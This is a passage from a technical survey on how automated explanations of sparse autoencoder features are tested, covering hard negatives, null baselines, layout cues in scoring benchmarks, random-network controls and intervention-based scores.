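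Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded to the inserted words, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues inserted the words in several ways and counted the strongest effect, which makes chance findings more likely. But in the 14 combinations that the main results cover, 44% of the features showed large effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

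They then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each combination, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples:

1. The model saw the feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts with their activations, and guessed which pattern of language the feature detects.
2. It wrote texts with this pattern but no reasoning. A text counted if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level seen on the original reasoning texts.
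3. It paraphrased reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest level.
4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three successes of each kind.

The explanation "reasoning" failed for all 248 features. The model found texts that activated the features without containing reasoning, and texts that contained reasoning but did not activate them. It classed 236 of the features, with high confidence, as responding to something other than reasoning. One text that activated a supposed reasoning feature began "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise", while a passage that reasoned about whether x is a rational number did not activate the same feature. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

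The result is strong evidence against "reasoning" as a label for these features, but the texts without reasoning are more convincing counterexamples than the paraphrases. A search for exceptions can show that they exist but not that they are common. If a label is right and its feature fires on 90% of the texts the label covers, thirty paraphrases would produce three failures on average, so a persistent search might find exceptions even to a good label. The texts without reasoning are stronger evidence because each had to activate the feature at more than half its highest level. The model that wrote the texts also gave the final verdict, and the activations can't show whether a paraphrase preserved the reasoning.

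A severe test rejects false explanations, but it is useful only if true ones usually pass. Running the same search on features whose explanations we know to be right would show how many correct explanations it rejects. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to features that researchers select by comparing activations. They don't rule out that a model spreads its reasoning over many features at once.

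The counterexamples can also help improve a label. For some of these features, "openings such as 'Let's break down'" would be a more accurate label than "reasoning". The explainer in *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations, tests them against the SAE and refines them over several rounds. Once an explainer has changed a label to fit a counterexample, that counterexample is no longer a severe test, so the final label needs new ones.

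### When the feature itself has exceptions

Hard negatives can lower the score of an explanation even when nobody could improve it. One cause is *feature absorption*, which Tian and colleagues illustrate with a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. SAE training favours having few features active at once, so the general feature may stay inactive on algebra texts while the narrower one activates instead. The two features are likely to be neighbours, so hard negatives taken from neighbouring features would include many algebra texts. The label "mathematics" would be wrong about all of them, because it implies that the general feature is active there.

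That penalty is fair if a better label exists. "Mathematics other than algebra" is short and clear, and an auditor should know about the exception. But some exceptions follow no pattern anyone can describe. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "words related to coffee" that fired on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms they tried. A label that listed those two words would fit the results, but nothing suggests it would predict which other words the feature fires on.

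Irregular exceptions put a ceiling on the score. Let s be the share of hard negatives that no reader could tell apart from active texts. An explanation that covers all the active texts must cover these as well, so its balanced accuracy can't be higher than

1 − s/2

If a search finds only negatives of this kind, s is 1 and even the best possible explanation scores 0.5. The more closely the negatives resemble the active texts, the more the test measures the feature's irregularities instead of the label's faults.

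Tian and colleagues' measure of *sensitivity* helps to show whether the label or the feature is at fault. A model writes new texts directly from activating examples, without a description, so a bad label can't lower the result. The model could then write a second set of texts from the label alone. If the feature fires on 90% of the texts based on examples but only 40% of those based on the label, the label is at fault. If it fires on 40% of both, the problem is probably the feature. EleutherAI faced a similar ambiguity in 2024, when many explanations failed to produce activating texts. The team thought the explanations might lack important context, or the model might have written poor examples.

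Paulo and Belrose also evaluate features without written explanations, because the usual procedure makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the feature. The two can differ a lot. In the SAE with about a million features, sensitivity and the usual interpretability score had a correlation of only 0.24.

In Tian and colleagues' blind check, 62 of the generated texts had failed to activate the feature, and the raters called only one of these "unrelated" to the examples. They rated all 16 texts written for other features "unrelated" or "weakly related", so they did not simply rate every text as related. The model had not copied the examples either. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with an activating example in 3.1% of comparisons, while two activating examples shared such a run in 3.7%.

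The estimate for each feature is rough because it comes from only ten new texts. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. If all 1,347 features with high interpretability scores were like that, about 44 would fire on five or fewer by chance, but 82 did. Chance could explain some of the 82, but not the 23 that fired on two or fewer. The sample is also selective, since only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues drew passed their filters.

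### One label for many features

An explanation can predict its feature well and still fit dozens of others. McCann calls this *descriptive collision* and defines a feature's collision cluster as all the features with exactly the same label. His 722 expert-labelled features have only 235 different labels, and 82% share theirs with at least one other feature. The 101 "plural nouns" features form the largest cluster. (The dataset's two parts, minus one duplicate, add up to 746 features, so McCann's total may be about 3% too low.)

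McCann also measures how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. If N is the number of features, a label provides on average

log₂ N − average of log₂ (size of the feature's cluster)

bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. For "plural nouns", 6.66 bits remain.

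He proves that ordinary detection can't reveal a collision between two features that have the same label and fire on the same test texts, because both get the same score. But no test that uses only activations on those texts could separate them. If the test includes texts on which only one of them fires, their scores can differ. McCann's *discrimination score* uses just such texts. For a feature f and each of k similar features g, a researcher collects pairs of texts:

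- t⁺, on which f fires and g does not
- t⁻, on which g fires and f does not

The scorer reads f's explanation and estimates the probability that each text activates f. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher probability, averaged over the similar features. McCann suggests using eight similar features with four pairs each, and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. He did not test the score on real features.

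For the "stop" feature, suppose one neighbour fires on exactly the 300 other windows with "stop". The broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", then gives both texts in every pair the same probability. McCann expects a score of about 0.5 in such a case, but his formula counts only pairs in which t⁺ gets a strictly higher probability, so it would give 0. If ties count half, the broad explanation gets 0.5 and the specific one 0.93, the same scores as with hard negatives. The discrimination score is then a hard-negative test in which the negatives are texts that particular neighbouring features fire on.

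The result therefore depends on which features count as similar. McCann measures similarity by dividing the number of texts on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. The neighbour in the "stop" example never fires on the same window as our feature, so its similarity is zero and the procedure would not select it. A feature that fires on all 400 windows with "stop" has a similarity of 0.25, but our feature then never fires alone, so no pairs exist. EleutherAI's measure, which compares directions, might select more useful neighbours. McCann expects the ranking of explanations to be roughly the same under different choices, but has not checked.

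The opposite problem arises when two features overlap almost completely. If each fires on 100 windows and they share 95, every pair has to come from the five windows unique to each feature. A label that fits the 95 shared windows could easily fail on the others. Some models may also represent the same concept in several layers, as McCann acknowledges. Two such features should get the same label, so a low discrimination score would reflect the duplication and would not show that the label is wrong.

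McCann's less compute-intensive proposal divides the detection score by the size of the collision cluster, which heavily penalizes correct labels that features share. A correct label with a detection score of 0.95 falls to 0.475 if one other feature has the same label. This is lower than the score a useless label gets from random guessing if no other feature has that label. If 101 features share the correct label, its score drops to 0.009. Including more layers in the dataset would lower the score further, even though the label and the feature stayed the same. Reporting the cluster size alongside the detection score would be better than combining them.

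Counting identical labels also misses labels that differ only in wording. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer, all with different labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". None of them collide by McCann's definition. The researchers wrote ten words or phrases to match each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. A reader therefore couldn't reliably predict from the labels which feature would respond most strongly, though the lists are too short to prove that the features are interchangeable.

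Features with identical labels can also behave differently. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", but they responded differently to the same text about coffee. One fired on the token "coff", which also occurs in "coffin". A hard negative about coffins would show that this feature's label is wrong, while a count of identical labels would treat all three features alike.

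Another way to test discrimination is to keep the texts and exchange the explanations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) does this for written explanations of a model's internal state, using 658 pairs of source texts. The hard negative here is a similar but wrong explanation. A language model answers a question about the pair with the right explanation, with the wrong one and with none. If L is the penalty for its predictions, the difference between right and wrong explanations has two parts:

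L(wrong) − L(right) = [L(none) − L(right)] + [L(wrong) − L(none)]

The difference between the scorer's results with the right explanation and with the wrong one combines how much the right one helps and how much the wrong one misleads. A difference of one bit could come entirely from either, so an explanation that gives the scorer no information could appear to discriminate well only because the alternative was misleading.

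## How can one tell that a score comes from the explanation?

A scorer can do well because the explanation is good, or because something else in the test reveals the answers. To tell these apart, researchers compare its score with a *null baseline*, the score a scorer can reach without the right explanation. If the baseline is just as high, the score is no evidence for the explanation.

### Counting the marks

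Chen looked for such giveaways in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Chen's baselines are simple rules that use only the layout of each item, such as how many tokens are marked and where, without reading the explanation or the text.

Layout matters because Neuronpedia's code marks active and inactive texts differently. In an active text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's maximum. In an inactive text, it marks n random tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens in the active texts, rounded up. Suppose the "stop" feature has an activation of 10 on "stop" and activations of 2 and 1 on the next two words. All three tokens are active, but only "stop" reaches 30% of the maximum. If every active text is like this, active texts get one mark each and inactive texts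 get three. In the real runs, active texts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive texts had 3.6.

The obvious rule is to answer "yes" unless a text has exactly n marks. This rule averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 runs for 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 SAE, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had read the explanations.

The rule needs n, which the code calculates from activations that a scorer is not given, so Chen also tried rules that don't need it. Under one, the answer is "yes" if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. Under another, it is "yes" if the marks form one unbroken stretch. Chen came up with both after seeing the data, then tested them unchanged on 500 new features. They reached 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, neither rule clearly beat the language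 models.

How well any such rule can do depends on how different the marks are. Let d be the largest difference between active and inactive texts in how often the marks have some property, such as "exactly n marks". The best balanced accuracy from the marks alone is then

½ × (1 + d)

If inactive texts get marks with the same distribution as active ones, d is zero and no rule of this kind beats 0.5. When Chen rebuilt the tests in this way, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, scored 0.861 when Chen reran it on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the rebuilt ones, so it had evidently not been relying on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different cue, which is whether the middle token is marked. Most of Neuronpedia's active texts have their peak in the middle, and Gemini accepted active texts 24 percentage points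 less often when the middle token had no mark.

### A criterion with two parts

Llama's score of 0.861 was weak evidence on the original items, because counting marks did better. Nearly the same score on the rebuilt items is far above anything the marks allow. Chen turns this into a criterion. Let S be the best score of any rule in a list drawn up in advance. A score is evidence about the explanation only if

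score with the right explanation > S ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

where a shuffled explanation is one that belongs to another feature. The first part excludes scores that the layout could account for. The second excludes scorers that beat the rules without needing the right explanation, perhaps by guessing from the text alone which words are likely to activate a feature.

Chen applied the same idea to simulation, where the scorer predicts an activation for every token. Neuronpedia's stored snippets for the GPT-2 features are 17 tokens long, and the activation usually peaks on the ninth. Always predicting a peak in the middle gave a correlation of about 0.72 with the real activations. The correlation was only 0.478 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

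To remove this cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, and added some random windows. Always guessing the same position then scored at most 0.015. Averaged over 49 features, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and it did better with the right explanation for 46 of the 49. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Because 0.019 is above 0.015, Llama strictly fails the second part of the criterion, so the criterion needs some allowance for chance.

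A broad explanation can easily meet the criterion. In a test of the "stop" feature with random inactive windows and no marks, layout rules and unrelated explanations both score about 0.50. The explanation "the word 'stop'" scores far higher, so it meets both parts of the criterion even though it leaves out "don't" and "won't".

### Score levels and orderings

Chen concludes that one can learn little about an explanation from the level of its score on these stored items. The level also depends on details unrelated to the explanation, such as window length. In a separate experiment with 43 features, Jev's correlation was 0.084 higher on 17-token windows than on 64-token ones, while centring the peak made almost no difference.

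Published rankings may still be right. Jev ranked features similarly on the stored snippets and on the new windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Its ranking on the stored snippets correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with the ranking from the rule that bets on the middle token. By the standard Chen had set in advance, this did not show that the cue distorts rankings. But it's unclear whether the test would have detected a distortion. When Chen planted a cue in the windows for half of the 43 features, the test detected harm in none of 200 trials, but the planted cue had raised the scores while hardly changing the ranking, so there was little distortion to detect.

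Chen could check one published comparison between SAEs, in which Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. The counting rule scored lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed the marks would have understated the larger SAE's lead. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, removing the cue changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama scored the smaller SAE slightly higher with or without the cue, and that difference could be due to chance, so the published ordering remains unconfirmed.

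### SAEs with random parts

Another kind of baseline applies the same procedure to features that should be meaningless. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the model Gemma 2 2B, keeping one part of each SAE random. In some, they fixed the decoder at its random starting values or let it change only slightly. In others, they fixed the part of the encoder that determines which inputs activate each feature.

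They scored 200 features per SAE by asking GPT-4o-mini which of 100 texts would activate the feature, when half of them did. In their main result, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 0.87 for SAEs with a random part and 0.90 for fully trained ones. They conclude that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but they don't conclude that SAEs are useless.

The similar scores come from SAEs with a random decoder, and the decoder plays no part in this test. The encoder determines where a feature fires, and the explainer and scorer use only that information. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the features of an otherwise unchanged SAE, the explanation score stayed at 0.790. Replacing the whole SAE with a random one that had the same average number of active features lowered the score to 0.694.

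| What is random | Score | Score of the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions in shuffled order (Chanin) | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Decoder kept close to random values (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The whole SAE (Chanin) | 0.694 | 0.790 |

The two studies used different test sets, so only scores in the same row are comparable. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Explanation scores therefore fall when the activations come from random directions, but they can't be used to detect a meaningless decoder. This matters to anyone who uses decoder directions to change a model's behaviour.

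### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In small models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that scores separated trained networks from random ones.

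A control helps to explain the overlap. Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each token, with new noise every time the token occurred. Scores fell almost to chance. The same code built the control's test items, so the scorer should have done better if it had been relying on the marks. More likely, the random networks' features responded to patterns in the text that the noise destroyed.

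A random network can preserve such patterns. Suppose its input is a sum of a few ingredients from a long list,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of an ingredient and most of the amounts z are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed but the amounts have not, so an SAE can still find features that fire when particular ingredients are present. Real networks also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

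### Insensitive scores or describable features

These results could mean that the scores are insensitive, so that accurate and inaccurate explanations score similarly. Or a short text may be able to correctly describe the activity of features in random networks, in which case the high scores are justified.

The evidence from random networks supports the second reading. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features tended to fire on one token or a few, whereas in the trained network, activity was spread more widely in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. A label that names a single word can be correct even if the network has learned nothing, so a high score shouldn't be treated as evidence of learning.

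But the first reading could also be partly true, because these tests used random inactive texts, on which broad explanations can score well. If a feature is active in 0.1% of texts and the scorer errs equally often on active and inactive ones, accuracies of 0.88 and 0.90 both give a precision below 1% when active texts are as rare as they naturally are. Trained and random SAEs could therefore score alike because the explanations of both are too broad.

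Swapping explanations among the features of a random network would help show whether the scores depend on the explanations. If the scores stayed high, high scores would not depend on having the right explanation. If they fell sharply, the explanations would contain real information about their features, and hard negatives could then show how specific that information is.

### How settings move the scores

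A score can also change with the procedure, even for the same feature. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of active examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for both models and all four scores they tested. On Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%.

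These shares describe scores for individual features. Comparisons between SAEs can be more reliable, because much of the noise from random draws cancels out in an average over hundreds of features. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the text collection in the same way. Average simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections, a spread much larger than the gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and random SAEs. Readers therefore can't directly compare even the average scores from two papers that use different collections.

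The problem is worse for people who select features by score, because for three of the four scores, the top ten features from two different draws overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new draws and reporting how well the feature rankings agree.

Chanin found a similar limit when comparing SAEs. Four variants of one SAE design, each trained from three random starting points, did not differ reliably in their explanation scores. Chanin also could not check whether these scores track an SAE's true quality, because the artificial data with known features contain no language to explain.

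A stable score doesn't necessarily come from the explanation. Chen points out that a cue present under every setting adds no variation, so experiments that vary the settings can't detect it. The counting rule would get high scores on repeated draws.

### When a test rejects every null

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) warns against trusting a test just because it rejects meaningless candidates. In its opening example, from physics, a simplified description of a system is tested on whether it can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems despite containing no information about them. Checking whether the description preserved quantities chosen in advance exposed the fault every time. Similarly, the explanation "English text" covers every active window and so has perfect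 recall.

In the paper's experiment with SAEs, the test rejected all 16 null features, including random directions and features that hardly ever fired. The test labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as in the data overall. The researchers then removed each accepted feature's contribution from the network and measured whether this hurt predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 accepted features, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity but different labels.

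The other labels may still be right despite the low figure of 45%. In two of the four SAEs, the removal test often failed on directions chosen because they should affect the token, so it may have missed real effects. A label can also correctly describe where a feature fires without describing what it does.

The enrichment test is less reliable for broad labels. Its score equals precision divided by the feature's base rate, which is how many times more often the label and the activity occur together than chance would predict. For the "stop" feature, "the word 'stop'" scores 25, well above the threshold of four. A label that covered 2,400 of the 10,000 windows, including all 100 active ones, would also pass, although the feature is inactive in 2,300 of the windows it covers.

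### Choosing a null baseline

Different baselines expose different faults, and most can't detect a broad explanation.

| Null baseline | If it scores nearly as high as the real case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The texts or their layout give the answers away | A broad explanation |
| Shuffled explanation | The scorer doesn't need the right explanation | A broad explanation |
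| Generic explanation | Extra detail earns little or nothing | Cues in the layout |
| Random feature | The score is no evidence that the network or SAE learned something | A wrong label |

The no-explanation baseline depends on how the scorer was trained. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored snippets, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. With the explanation left blank, it kept only 12% of this score, which suggests that it relied heavily on explanations, though the drop was partly because it had never seen a blank one in training. A copy trained without any explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of the first model's score, and this is a better estimate of how well activations can be predicted from the snippets alone.

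When explanations are shuffled among features, some are still right by accident. In McCann's study, 101 of the 722 features had the label "plural nouns". If one of these features gets the label of another feature chosen at random, there is about a 14% chance that the new label is also "plural nouns". A researcher should exclude such matches, and should check that wrong explanations don't exaggerate the difference between the original and shuffled scores by misleading the scorer.

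A generic explanation works best as a comparison when it is a broader version of the explanation being tested. For the "stop" feature, "English text" is too easy to beat because it never scores better than chance. "The word 'stop'" is harder to beat. It scores higher than the specific explanation when the inactive windows are random but lower when half of them are hard negatives, so only the second test rewards the specific explanation's extra condition.

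Researchers use random features to test claims about the network or the SAE, so a high score for a random feature doesn't count against the explanation of a trained feature. To find out whether that explanation is too broad, a researcher still has to compare it with a broader one on inputs where the two disagree.

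## Should explanations also be tested by changing the activations?

Hard negatives and null baselines test only whether an explanation correctly describes when a feature is active. "Fires on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would still be right if the feature had no effect because no later layer of the network used it. A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes the model's output in a stated way, for example that switching it off after "don't stop" makes "believing" a less likely next word.

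This claim can fail even if the original explanation is correct. Later layers may not use the feature, or may get the same information from another one. The feature may also push the output towards something other than what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition but promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

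The usual explanation scores can't detect such differences, which is why they stayed the same when Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Besides observing when neurons fire, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses them for the concepts in their explanations. For neurons explained as "years", the test could go like this:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neurons' activations.
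2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. Huang and colleagues used 256 pairs per task and included only tasks the model could already do. The tasks covered a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which account for 27% of the explanations in OpenAI's release.

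They ranked the neurons for each concept and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. Ranking by explanation score worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. It did better than random only for numbers, and even there it did far worse than ranking neurons by how closely their activity tracked the concept in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that second ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

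This is strong evidence against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit. Activations may still be informative about effects, because the successful ranking also relied on them, though it had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves.

The results are less informative about any single explanation. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour, perhaps because the network spreads each concept over hundreds of neurons. They also point out that a vague explanation doesn't determine which task to test. Two neurons might both be explained as "numerical values" even though one in an early layer detects numbers and one in a later layer compares them.

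### Explanations of a feature's effect

Another approach is to describe the effect directly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. They developed *intervention scoring* for such cases:

1. Collect texts that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it fires.
2. Increase the feature's activation there, and show the explainer which next tokens became more probable in ten of the texts. The explainer writes a short description of the effect.
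3. Let the model continue 30 other texts by up to eight tokens, with and without the increase.
4. Ask a scorer model how probable the explanation is as a description of what each passage has more of than usual.

The score is

average log p(explanation | changed text) − average log p(explanation | unchanged text)

A strong enough change to a feature's activation can make a model produce the same words whatever the input, and that effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features at equal strength, adjusting the change to each one until it shifted the next-token probabilities by a set amount.

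Explanations of trained SAE features scored higher than both explanations of random SAE features and explanations shuffled among features. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a feature with a poor input explanation may still have an effect that is easy to describe.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote output descriptions using two methods that take less compute. *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. *TokenChange* increases the feature's activation on 32 random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both methods, an explainer turns the list into a description.

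To test a description, they held the feature it described at a high activation, which is called *steering*, while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. A judge model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

In the output test on one group of SAE features in Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly for 49% of descriptions based on activating examples, 57% of those from VocabProj and 55% of those from TokenChange. Descriptions based on activating examples were usually better at predicting inputs. For neurons in a Llama model, 86% of these descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test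 fairly noisy.

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate features that seem never to fire. Using prompts built from the two methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of such features in SAEs trained on the model's main internal state, but 9% in SAEs trained on the outputs of its MLP layers.

They then compared the two kinds of description for 100 features that passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was more general or added a different aspect.

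*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions were equivalent for only 29%. One feature fires on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The 29% figure is rough, since two human raters agreed on the type of relation for only 70% of a sample of 40 features.

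### What activations reveal about effects

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) gives a mathematical reason for such mismatches. Researchers find features related to a behaviour using scores such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the probability of the right answer. The paper examines whether these scores determine what happens when somebody changes the feature.

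They measure the effect by the intervention's *attribution*:

attribution = average of (change in internal state) · (gradient of the output)

The gradient measures how quickly the output responds to a small change in each number of the internal state. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

In one of their examples, a model's internal state has two numbers that are always equal on natural inputs, but the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. A model whose output depended only on the first number would produce the same observations on natural inputs, so no score calculated from those observations could distinguish the two models.

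Guo and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an intervention moves the internal state in a direction that the observed inputs never move it, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. Each group in their experiments had at most 11 prompts, so its internal states could vary in at most ten directions. A larger and more varied set would leave fewer directions unexplored, so the proof matters most for small sets of similar prompts.

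They also measured the gap for four SAEs on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They fitted a straight line to predict the log probability of the right answer from a feature's activity at the last token. For features selected by one discovery method, the attribution of steering was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the line's slope.

When Guo and colleagues *ablated* single features, which means setting their activations to zero, gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, while the fitted lines did so in only 17% to 35%. The lines did worse than random guessing partly because they predicted no change for features that never fire at the last token, and the researchers counted these predictions as wrong.

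In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, so it illustrates the gap between a feature's rank and its effect but doesn't show how common that gap is.

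Gradients need only one backward pass through the network per prompt, but they describe the effects of small changes. Their predictions were still fairly accurate when Guo and colleagues steered a feature by its highest observed activation. At five times that level, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

The experiments rank features and do not score written explanations. But detection and fuzzing also use only the activations on given texts, so a high score on either does not guarantee that changing the activations will have any particular effect.

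### Testing many features

Intervening on thousands of features can also produce many false positives, as Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. If 10,000 features have no effect and each test has a 5% false positive rate, about 500 will pass by chance.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) proposes a solution that compares pairs of runs with and without a feature. The test turns the results into an *e-process*, a running measure of the evidence that the task depends on the feature. Like the bettor's fortune in the betting interpretation of the log score, the e-process starts at 1 and grows when bets that ablation will do harm pay off. If the task doesn't depend on the feature, the e-process can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore check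 the results after every pair and stop whenever they like, which would produce too many false positives in an ordinary significance test.

A procedure called *e-BH* then limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features. With K candidates and a limit of α, it accepts the largest group of k features in which every feature's evidence has reached

K ÷ (α × k)

With 89 candidates and a limit of 5%, a feature accepted alone would need a value of 1,780, while six features accepted together would each need about 297. The limit holds even if the results for different features depend on one another.

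On an artificial task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it was more likely to find features with larger effects. Khera also tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply "Mary". The procedure accepted six of 89 candidates. Enkhbayar's method, which compares each feature with an artificial copy and involves no ablation, accepted none on the same data.

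Five of the six accepted features had published explanations that fitted the task. This is encouraging, but it would mean more if compared with the share of the other 83 features whose explanations also fitted. The procedure tests whether the task needs a feature, so a feature can pass even if its explanation is wrong. Testing the explanation would require betting on the specific effect it predicts.

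### Vague effects

An explanation can also be vague about what a feature does. Nearly any change to a model's internal state alters its output a little, so an explanation such as "affects the tone" would fit almost every feature, and an intervention could hardly refute it.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with their own score. At first they used the share of the ten most promoted tokens that a description covered, which they found "easy to game" because a broad description could cover all of them. They then subtracted credit for suppressed tokens:

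output score = (promotion covered − suppression covered) ÷ total promotion

Suppose steering raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "small" by 1, and lowers those of "fierce" by 3 and "grim" by 1. "Affectionate words" covers two of the three promoted tokens and "adjectives" covers all three, so "adjectives" gets the higher original score. Under the new score, "affectionate words" gets 5/6, or 0.83, while "adjectives" gets (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33. But the correction works only because the suppressed tokens are adjectives. If they were punctuation marks, "adjectives" would get a perfect score, since there is no penalty for covering tokens whose scores don't change.

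The judge in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test can also miss explanations that are too broad. For the feature that promotes war, the explanation "politics and conflict" would probably be enough for the judge to pick out the right texts, because two random features are unlikely to promote either. Using texts steered by similar features would make the test harder, as hard negatives do for input explanations. *SAEExplainer* still used random features for this comparison in 2026.

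Intervention scoring gives less credit to an explanation that was already probable before steering. Suppose steering raises the probability of "reputation" from 0.1% to 10%, and the probability of "abstract nouns" from 2% to 20%. "Reputation" gains 6.6 bits and "abstract nouns" only 3.3. But because the comparison is with unsteered text, "strange wording" might gain bits when almost any feature is steered hard enough. A researcher could check this by scoring the same explanation on texts steered equally strongly by other features.

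*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses an ablation test in which removing a feature must hurt predictions of the token in its label more than other predictions. Features with different labels serve as the null comparison.

Whether an explanation passes still depends on the choice of intervention. Removing the feature had the predicted effect for 45% of features, and activating it where it was normally inactive had the predicted effect for 65%. At least one of the two tests was passed by 70%. Failing one intervention test is therefore weak evidence against an explanation.

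### Input descriptions as a goal of their own

Oikarinen and colleagues defend judging input descriptions only by how well they describe a feature's response to inputs. They argue that people usually want explanations to help them understand a model better, but that this goal is too vague to measure. They therefore define the goal of an input-based explanation more narrowly, as a human-understandable approximation of the function from inputs to activations. They treat explanations of outputs as a different type with a different goal.

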